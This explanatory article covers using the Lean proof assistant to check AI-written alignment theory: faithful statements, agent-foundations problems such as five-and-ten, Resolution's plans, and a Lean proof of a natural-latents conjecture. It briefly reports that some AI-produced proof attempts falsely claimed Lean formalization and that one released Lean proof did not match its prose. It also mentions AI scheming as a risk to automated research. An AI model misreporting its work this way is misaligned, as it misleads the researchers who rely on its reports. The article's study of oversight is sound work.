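# Using proof assistants to check alignment theory written by AI

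## What does a proof assistant check, and what is agent foundations?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs as code in a formal language, and the program checks every step. Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how it relieves them of much of the checking that long proofs used to require. Some proofs are now too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct.

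AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment researchers work mostly with mathematics, looking for definitions and theorems about agents, which are systems that hold beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions. They call this work agent foundations. If an AI system did this work in Lean, a proof assistant, people would not have to trust each step of its reasoning, because Lean would check the steps. How much this would establish depends on exactly what Lean checks.

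### How Lean works

Every expression in Lean has a type, which is roughly like a set in ordinary mathematics. For instance, the number 1 can have the type ℕ, the natural numbers. Claims are types too, and a proof of a claim is an object of that type. *Lean: A Different Take on Verification* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, explains that a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, which is mechanical.

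A small example, adapted from the same notes, has all the parts:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : IsOdd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines "n is odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some k, and `Prop` marks the result as a claim rather than a number. The second line is a theorem. Its name comes first, then a colon, then the statement `IsOdd 3`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here consists of the value k = 1 and a routine check that 3 = 2·1 + 1. Larger theorems also have hypotheses, which come before the colon. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 2026) gives an example in which the hypotheses are that two real numbers a and b are not negative, and the conclusion is that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2.

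The meaning of `IsOdd 3` depends entirely on the definition above it. If the first line had used `2 * k`, the second would mean that 3 is even, which is false. A formal statement therefore includes every definition it depends on, and every definition those depend on, down to the most basic ones in the library.

Most people write tactics instead of writing proof objects like this directly. Tactics are small programs, such as `decide` above, that search for the object and build it. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the final checking, then checks the finished object, so nobody needs to trust the search, whether a tactic, a person or a language model carried it out. Lean's own kernel is about 8,000 lines of code, by Freer and Subramanian's count. An AI can make many failed attempts before it finds a proof without making the accepted proof any less reliable.

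### Axioms and "sorry"

Proofs have to start somewhere. Lean's start from its built-in logic and three standard axioms:

- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two claims equal if each implies the other.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) allows one to build new objects by counting old ones as the same. The integers come from pairs of natural numbers this way: (3, 1) and (4, 2) both stand for the integer 2.
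- Choice (`Classical.choice`) supplies an element of any nonempty type without specifying which.

Users can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot test whether these are true, or even consistent with the rest. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* demonstrates the danger in two lines of code. The first declares a falsehood as an axiom, and the second derives 2 = 5 from it.

An author can fill a gap in an unfinished Lean proof with `sorry`, which closes any goal. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, calls it a universal proof. Lean still compiles the file, but with a warning. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom, `sorryAx`, so the command `#print axioms` will reveal it. The command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems it relies on. This check is needed because Lean's editor shows a double blue tick beside a theorem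 even when a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the command on the five headline theorems of Alpöge's proof and found only the three standard axioms.

If the kernel accepts a theorem and the list of axioms is clean, then the conclusion follows from the hypotheses by Lean's logic and the three axioms, given the definitions in the file and in the libraries it imports. This assumes that the kernel has no soundness bugs, which would let a false proof through. Lean has had at least one such bug, and several independently written kernels now offer protection against others. The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind.

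### A Fermat statement that compiles and is false

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician's blog Xena, contains a short piece of code that looks like this claim. Here it is under another name, with a theorem underneath:

```lean
import Mathlib

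def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem claim_is_false : ¬ FermatClaim := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The definition compiles because it is a well-formed claim, which is all Lean checks in a definition. But the claim is false, because ℕ in Lean contains 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem below it turns Buzzard's counterexample into a proof. It assumes the claim, substitutes 0, 0, 0 and 3, and derives a contradiction. Adding the hypotheses that a, b and c are not zero fixes the definition.

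A `def` of this kind states a claim without proving it. Mathematicians use "theorem" for both the statement and the proof, as Buzzard remarks, and this habit misleads people in Lean. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved something, illustrates the distinction with 2 + 2 = 5, a claim that anyone can define and name in Lean without proving it. Lean also doesn't check that a name matches its statement, so a user can call any statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

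People will notice the mistake in Buzzard's example because the kernel will never accept a proof of the false claim. A misstatement that happens to be true is more troublesome because it can have a valid proof. Only a person who reads the statement and knows what it should be can then catch the error.

### Mathlib, and what happens when a definition is missing

For much of mathematics, people have already done that reading. Mathlib is Lean's community library of definitions and proved theorems. By March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors, according to Freer and Subramanian. Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. Mathlib's maintainers have also checked its versions of several famous claims against the ordinary mathematics.

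The Riemann hypothesis was among these. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of it for Mathlib more than a year and a half before Alpöge's proof. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines of that proof to learn what it proved. Volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement, and two programs, including Comparator, confirmed that the final theorem in Alpöge's code matched it exactly. Human judgement was needed for the definition, which a specialist can read in one sitting and which builds on a library that many people use and correct.

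The arrangement suits the way people now produce Lean code. In autoformalization, AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Taylor uses the word only when a language model writes the code with little human input, and says "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements. He writes that in February 2026, autoformalizing a research paper was far from trivial and the code was very poor. By November, Liehr, Taylor and their co-authors had published a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. Authors still have to read the output. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor found he could check that a model had formalized his own papers correctly, but he already knew what those papers meant, and nobody disputes the basic notions of his field.

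When Mathlib lacks the definitions a statement needs, people have much more code to read. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. In November 2026, a proposed Lean version of the statement, without a proof, relied on over 10,000 lines of new code to supply what Mathlib lacked. Readers can at least compare those lines with textbooks, because geometers agree on what the conjecture is.

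### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations have no such textbook to compare with. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies a real phenomenon, agents, using almost entirely mathematical methods, but researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, illustrates the difficulty. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in all of these environments. But AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game,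 who acts on the game through a controller and never has to think about himself. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to influence. It is smaller than that world and made of the same material, the world may contain copies of it, and other parts of the world can alter it.

Several of the field's questions come from this change of position. One is how an agent should work out what would happen if it acted differently, when it may be able to prove what it is going to do. Another is how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, is an obstacle here because it prevents a reasoning system from consistently trusting systems more powerful than itself. A third is how an AI could be corrigible, meaning that it lets people modify it and even helps them, although being modified would usually hinder whatever goal it has. Other work,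 including the research on natural latents posted under LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* tag, concerns the concepts an agent forms. A natural latent is a variable that explains all the dependence between the parts of a system and that one can work out from each part alone.

In each case, much of the work is defining the question. Nobody can prove that a design is corrigible until someone has defined corrigibility, and a poor definition makes the proof worthless however carefully a machine checks it. So the field produces definitions as much as theorems. Altair's model for this is Alan Turing's work on computability in the 1930s. Turing found a definition of computation that captured what engineers wanted to build, and Altair argues that researchers could then make progress on important questions without going back to check against the real world.

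A long reply underneath Altair's essay disputes the comparison with computation. The commenter argues that computation may be almost unique among informal ideas in how neatly it could be formalized, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful but forget the far larger amount that didn't. The commenter thinks researchers should test their definitions on the agents already available, namely humans and current AI models. Altair answers in the essay that current models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Turing's case shows that a definition can succeed in this way, but one success is little evidence of how often others will. Lean could not settle the dispute, because both sides could agree that every theorem in the field is correct and still disagree about whether any of them concerns agents.

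### Faithful, adequate, applicable

Three separate questions arise about a machine-checked theorem in alignment:

- *Is the statement faithful?* A faithful statement is a formal statement that has the same content as the written mathematics it stands for.
- *Is the definition adequate?* An adequate definition is a mathematical definition that captures the informal concept it is meant to capture.
- *Is the theorem applicable?* An applicable theorem is one whose assumptions hold, closely enough, of the real system about which someone wants to reason.

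The five-and-ten problem, a theorem that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, is a short example. An agent that wants money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It decides by searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

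One would expect it to take the ten. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the five. The proof uses Löb's theorem: for any sentence P, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose the agent had a proof of P. Since 5 is larger than 0, it would take the five. The first half of P would then be true, because the agent would get 5. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in formal logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of P would make P true. This reasoning can be carried out in the agent's own proof system, so Löb's theorem yields a proof of P. The agent finds that proof and takes the five.

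Suppose an AI puts this into Lean, with `agent n` for what the agent takes after a search of length n. A faithful statement would be `∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, agent n = 5`, meaning that from some length onward the agent always takes the five. The shorter `∀ n, agent n = 5` is false, since a search of length 0 finds nothing and the agent falls back on the ten. A more worrying version is `∃ n, agent n = 5`. It is true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but it leaves open whether a slightly longer search would bring the agent back to the ten. To notice the difference, someone has to compare the code with the English statement. They would also have to check the underlying definitions, which fix what counts as a proof, in which formal system, and how a program can refer to its own source code.

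Even if the Lean statement is faithful, the agent's reasoning still contains the sentence "if I take the ten I get 0", although the universe's code pays 10 for taking the ten. The sentence is true in formal logic, for the reason just given, but it is wrong about what *would* happen if the agent took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the "if … then" of formal logic does not adequately define the conditional that a decision-maker needs. They call the agent's proof spurious and count a better account of such conditionals among the field's open problems. Lean could certify every step of the argument without revealing this problem, because the fault lies in a choice of definition that the theorem takes as given.

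The theorem applies to a machine only if it has its own source code, chooses only by searching for proofs about that code, and has enough time. The result also depends on the order of the options, and Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making the five the action that follows a successful search and the ten the default. A trained language model does not choose its words by searching for proofs about its own program, so we can't infer from the theorem which banknote it would take. Agents that reason with probabilities could have a similar problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious counterfactuals, but showing this would require a different theorem or an experiment.

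## Why ask AI to do alignment theory in a proof assistant?

Lean can rule out mistakes in a proof, but it cannot show that a definition is adequate or that a theorem applies to a real machine. Ruling out mistakes may still be worth a lot if AI is about to write most of the proofs. The argument for doing alignment theory in Lean goes like this:

1. AI can produce more theory than people can referee.
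2. A flawed proof can look convincing, so a quick reading will not expose it.
3. Lean's kernel will reject it at little cost, whoever wrote it.
4. People therefore need to read only the statement, along with the definitions it depends on.

### More proofs than referees

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard writes on Xena that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Mathematics has thousands of specialists who might notice such an error, but agent foundations has so few that a release a tenth of that size would overwhelm them.

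Experts miss errors too. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians then began checking it intensively, and two months later a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, as Anthropic recounts in its article on formalizing the theorem.

AI-written proofs can be harder to referee than Wiles's. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI developers ten research questions, called First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that AI systems had correctly solved six to eight of them across all attempts. But the attempts also included a lot of garbage, and some wrong solutions came with claims that they had been formalized in Lean. OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were right, according to Litt's account, which Bessis quotes at length in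 *The fall of the theorem economy*. Models have improved a lot since February, but a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

One could instead ask AI to referee ordinary written proofs. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). This kind of refereeing is quick and needs no translation into Lean. A person can check an error the model reports by reading the passage, but has to trust the model when it reports no errors, which is what using Lean was meant to avoid.

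### What is left to read

Once someone has compiled a Lean proof and exported it, checking it again is quick, and the result doesn't depend on who sent the file. Sutherland checked the exported Riemann proof with con-leche, a program independent of Lean's own kernel. The check took under four minutes on 64 processor threads and used about 50 GB of memory.

The statement is tiny compared with the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the whole claim is in two of the code's 175,187 files. The Riemann hypothesis is a two-line definition in Mathlib, which Sutherland reproduces. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but a theorem about corrigibility would probably need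 definitions that nobody has vetted.

### From a suggestion to an organization

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from December 2024, urged alignment researchers to prepare formal definitions and banks of questions for AI that could prove theorems to work on. This human work comes first because a prover can't begin until someone has stated a problem.

By April 2026 the same idea had become a proposal for supervising AI. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, starts from a discussion among colleagues about AI research tools. One worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim and trust. Another had seen students who were sure they had found something but could neither explain it nor catch its errors. Miranda replies that they are assuming one person has to read everything to check it. In mathematics, a computer can check the proof while a person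 checks that the formal statement means the same as the informal theorem. Comparing the two statements takes far less work than checking a long proof.

Miranda concedes that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. In a later addition to the essay, he discusses an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture and says he doesn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He expects informal review to fall further behind as AI's arguments become too hard for experts to follow.

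The essay is less convincing on how far this could go. Miranda suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically because probability theory is so flexible. But a language can be able to express a concept long before anyone finds the right way to express it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's conditionals could be stated in formal logic, but they were still the wrong conditionals.

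Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, is a much larger bet on automating alignment theory. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it. The other founders are:

- Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from the institute's alignment team.
- Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Murfet had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct its research.

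Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has since granted Resolution $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, including some money to pass on to others, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years.

The founders argue that theory allows more automation. An AI system can pursue many lines of research at once, but most of the output is useless unless someone can tell real progress from apparent progress. Experiments and proofs both help with this, and the founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". With both, people can supervise more work in parallel.

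Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, for example. These are theorems that a way of training AI makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if training time, data and similar quantities are large enough. One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can assess them. Resolution hopes to prove such a guarantee under assumptions about training, because it does not expect to prove one for neural networks. It then hopes to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

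Resolution supports using proofs to filter AI's work, but not necessarily checking every proof by machine, in Lean or otherwise. Its launch post plans for AI to do *informal* mathematics in a back-and-forth with people. The founders also say that their theories will be simplified enough that even a formal proof should be followed up with experiments. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI isn't scheming, because models make mistakes, some of which are very hard to catch in work that relies on a researcher's judgement.

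Resolution's agent foundations team has five members: Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the field began. Their current projects concern concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory. The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, but Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it isn't clear to him how much this will help. He also thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

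### What AI could prove by late 2026

In December 2024, the plan depended on abilities AI did not yet have. Since then, AI has written Lean proofs of two of the most famous theorems in mathematics.

Claude, Anthropic's AI, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem between August 7 and August 17, 2026, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Dozens of copies worked in parallel, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems and producing about six billion tokens (words and word fragments). Early attempts failed because the copies lost track of the project's state. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of which statements depend on which.

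In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the other statements, usually checked one another's before starting on a proof, and caught several false ones early. A false intermediate statement could have wasted days, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of the false statement. People could therefore leave 29,500 statements unread. This worked because the final statement used only definitions already in Mathlib.

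The Riemann proof was new mathematics. In August, Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but the attempt led to a smaller new result, which Anthropic reports was also formalized. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge's timeline for the full proof runs from October 6 to November 16. Five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten version less than a hundredth as long.

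| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis, first version | Riemann hypothesis, compact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 17 million | 76,000 |
| Time to produce | 11 days | about 6 weeks | 5 days after the first |
| Compiling | on 96 cores with 500 GB of memory | 21 hours on a large cloud machine | 1 to 2 hours on 12 cores with 24 GB |

The compile times for the Riemann proofs are from Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The machine in the Fermat column is the one Anthropic lent Buzzard after his own ran out of memory. Agents needed only three personal Claude subscriptions and three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

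Measuring how often AI fails requires a fixed list of problems, because famous successes leave out the failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) used two such lists. Its best agent settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (about 9%). The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which just alternated between writing Lean and running it, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

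If alignment researchers had the bank of questions that the 2024 post asked for, with a hundred formal conjectures in it, trying them all at the same success rates and prices would cost tens of thousands of dollars and settle between two and nine. That would be useful to a field this small. The rates date from May 2026, though, and are probably too low for December's models. No one knows whether conjectures about agents are as hard as Erdős's. They may be easier, since fewer people have tried them, and AI has proved one, about natural latents, in Lean. But researchers can't state the conjectures formally without definitions, and finding good definitions may be the harder part.

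### Would an unreadable proof help?

*A New Consciousness of Mathematics* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion, in which people come to understand the argument. AI and Lean have made the first two stages much faster. Agent foundations may need digestion most, since Gillen describes the field's purpose as developing new theory for understanding minds.

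Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, makes a similar objection about mathematics in general. He quotes William Thurston, a Fields medalist: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." He says his own second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was finding the concepts that made it easy to state, and he considers two definitions in that paper his real innovation. Mathematicians used to reward the proof because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea. AI can now produce a proof in which nobody can identify a new idea. In the First Proof solutions, Litt noticed that human authors often invented new objects and terms as they went, but the models rarely did.

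The Riemann proof partly supports this. Three days after its release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. A draft in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages.

In the five-and-ten problem, the proof that the agent takes the five exposed the faulty conditional, so researchers could see what was wrong with the agent. If an AI had given them only a certificate that the agent takes the five, they would have known only that something was wrong. Understanding the proof also matters when a theorem's assumptions hold only roughly, as they would for any real AI system. Someone who knows where the proof uses an assumption can guess how much of the conclusion still holds without it. Dividing the code among a thousand experts wouldn't give anyone that understanding, because each would understand only a fragment. And people who come to depend on theory they can't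 follow may gradually lose the ability to direct the research.

Miranda answers that people need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not every line of a generated proof. That is often enough to use a theorem. For example, volunteers didn't have to understand the Riemann proof before combining it with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. But repairing a theorem whose assumptions turn out to be false requires more understanding.

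People can also work on understanding a proof after it has been checked, and in the Riemann case they started at once. Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorem did not use, but this removed at most 8%. Sernau's rewrite shortened the code far more. It has a compact version, which Jay estimates corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, and a version of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers. Only 6.6% of the original code was the final argument. The rest built the tools for it, many of which were established theories that Mathlib lacked.

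Others wrote guides. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. It also isolates the one hard estimate. Lean has checked that the Riemann hypothesis follows from this estimate, so a reader can study the estimate and the deduction separately. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems and available two days after the announcement. It is far from complete. It reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms and proves none of them outright.

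Guides of this kind bring back some of the need for trust that Lean had removed, because Lean's kernel checks the code and not the prose beside it, and the two can differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not match the written proof. A reader of an AI-written guide could therefore understand an argument that nobody had checked.

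Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can understand, though formal proof may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI's output. For alignment theory, this suggests using Lean to decide which proofs deserve a careful reading. More than a hundred volunteers were working on the Riemann proof within days. A lemma about trust between agents won't attract that many, but it may not need them. The proof that the agent takes the five fits in a paragraph, and if AI's proofs in agent foundations are similarly short, researchers can read the ones that Lean accepts.

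## How did AI prove a conjecture about natural latents in Lean?

On August 11, 2026, the alignment researcher David Lorell published a Lean proof of a conjecture about natural latents. He and John Wentworth had announced a proof in ordinary mathematics a year earlier, but two readers found a fatal mistake in it. Lorell used language models to produce the new proof and did not publish a prose version. Lean accepts the proof, and other researchers have checked that it proves the right statement.

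### What a natural latent is

A latent variable is a quantity that isn't observed directly but helps explain what is observed. One example involves a labelled coin, like the one in *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), which offered a reward for proving the conjecture. Suppose a drawer holds two types of coin. One type lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each coin's label gives its type and a random serial number. Someone picks a coin without reading the label and tosses it 400 times. Let X be the number of heads in the first 200 tosses and Y the number in the last 200.

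X helps to predict Y, because a high first count suggests a coin that favours heads. But once the label is known, knowing X doesn't improve the prediction. The label therefore *mediates* between X and Y, meaning it accounts for all the dependence between them. The label is also *redundant*, since either count is enough to work it out. A natural latent has both properties. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the temperature of a gas as another example. Measuring any one part of the gas reveals its temperature, and the detailed states of distant parts are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

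The serial number is why there are two definitions. No number of tosses will reveal it, so neither count determines the whole label. But someone who has seen X learns almost nothing more about the label from Y. The whole label is a *stochastic* natural latent, which requires only that each observation give as much information about the latent as both together. The type alone is a *deterministic* natural latent, which requires that each observation practically determine the latent's value.

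Wentworth and Lorell prefer the deterministic kind. One can add any amount of irrelevant noise to a stochastic latent, whereas *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) proved that deterministic latents are approximately unique, apart from the names of their values. Deterministic latents also give a cleaner version of the theorem that motivates the definition. In that theorem, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when one agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of another agent's. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data. If the conjecture is true, anyone who finds a good stochastic latent can be sure that a fairly good deterministic one exists too.

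### Measuring the errors

Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the conjecture needs a measure of error. It uses two quantities from information theory:

- H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty before anyone looks, and none afterwards.
- I(A;B|C) is how much of someone's uncertainty about A goes away when they learn B, if they already know C.

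A stochastic latent V has three errors. The mediation error, I(X;Y|V), is the dependence between X and Y that remains once V is known. The redundancy errors, I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X), measure how much one observation adds about V when the other is already known. For a deterministic latent G, the mediation error is I(X;Y|G) and the redundancy errors are H(G|X) and H(G|Y), the uncertainty about G that remains after seeing one observation.

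An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, calculates one of these errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice and Bob each toss it 1,000 times, and G is whichever side came up more often for Alice. Bob's tosses alone leave an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about G, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair.

Once X is known, learning Y cannot remove more uncertainty about G than remains, so I(G;Y|X) is never larger than H(G|X). Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, with errors no larger. The conjecture concerns the opposite direction, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, explain why it is easy to prove when all the errors are zero. In that case, the possible pairs of X and Y values fall into blocks that have no value of X or Y in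 common, and X and Y are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. With small errors, the blocks overlap and this argument fails.

### The conjecture, with a small example

In the form that Lorell proved, the conjecture says that there is a number C with the following property. For all X and Y with finitely many values, and for every latent V, some function G of X and Y satisfies

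I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ].

C is chosen before the distribution, so the same C has to work for every distribution, however many values X and Y can take. If C could depend on the distribution, the theorem would give no general guarantee.

Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped with probability 0.1. Someone who knows X has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, so the two bits share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information. G can always be a constant or a copy of X. A constant G is perfectly redundant but explains none of the shared information, so its only error is a mediation error of 0.531 bits. If G copies X, it explains all of the shared information, and its only error is the 0.469 bits of uncertainty that someone who knows Y still has about G.

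No other function does better than the copy. The four possible outcomes can be placed at the corners of a square so that neighbouring corners share a value of X or a value of Y. If G differs between two neighbours, someone who knows only the shared value is unsure about G, which adds half of 0.469 bits to the total. If G changes once on the way around the square, it must change again to return to its starting value. Every G that isn't constant therefore adds at least 0.469 bits to the total.

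A stochastic latent can do much better. Let V be a random bit that equals the common value of X and Y with probability 0.96 when they agree, and is a fair coin toss when they disagree.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Sum, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 |
| G = X | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 |
| V, scored as stochastic | 0.059 | 0.105 and 0.105 | 0.269 |

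V would have a sum of 0.905 bits if scored as a deterministic latent, because neither X nor Y comes close to determining its value. The best deterministic sum here is about 1.75 times V's actual sum, so C must be at least that large. Under the conjecture, this ratio has an upper bound that holds for all distributions.

### The 2025 proof and its mistake

*$500 Bounty Problem* appeared on April 21, 2025. On August 22, Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty with their own proof. They concluded that if each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, a deterministic latent exists with errors of at most about 9ε. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result. In September they rewrote their main paper around deterministic latents, which they believed no longer required giving up any generality.

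The proof began by *resampling* the latent, which means replacing V with a new value V′ drawn from the distribution of V given Y. Since V′ depends on X only through Y, one of the redundancy errors becomes exactly zero, but the other may grow. In a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that it could grow at most ninefold. They then adjusted the latent until reducing any error would increase another, and showed that they could merge any of its overlapping values, after which one observation determined the latent exactly.

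The argument for the factor of nine had three steps:

1. Replace V with a latent that equals V with some small probability and is otherwise blank. All the errors shrink in the same proportion, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. When errors are tiny, replace the usual measure of difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with a squared distance that obeys ordinary geometry.
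3. Get from one distribution to the other in three hops, each of length at most √ε. The total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

Jeremy Gillen, now on Resolution's agent foundations team, and Alfred Harwood were studying the proof to get practice with natural latents and perhaps improve the constant. After about 20 hours, they found that the second step fails. The approximation is accurate only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, but the first step just makes both probabilities small. For example, it might shrink 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001. The difference between them is now tiny, but their ratio is still 2, so shrinking them further doesn't make the approximation more accurate.

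Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell strengthened it, and soon there were cases in which the growth had no limit, so no larger constant could fix the lemma. This was in mid-October 2025, about eight weeks after the proof appeared. At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought there was more than an 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

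Numerical experiments had done little to guard against error. Wentworth and Lorell had searched for the worst case by computer and concluded that the true factor was probably smaller than nine. They had seen similar counterexamples, with almost all the probability on one outcome, but attributed them to rounding error. One of the two readers made the same assumption and spent a day looking for the bug. The pair settled the matter by switching to software that calculates to any desired precision. They then found a bug in that software as well.

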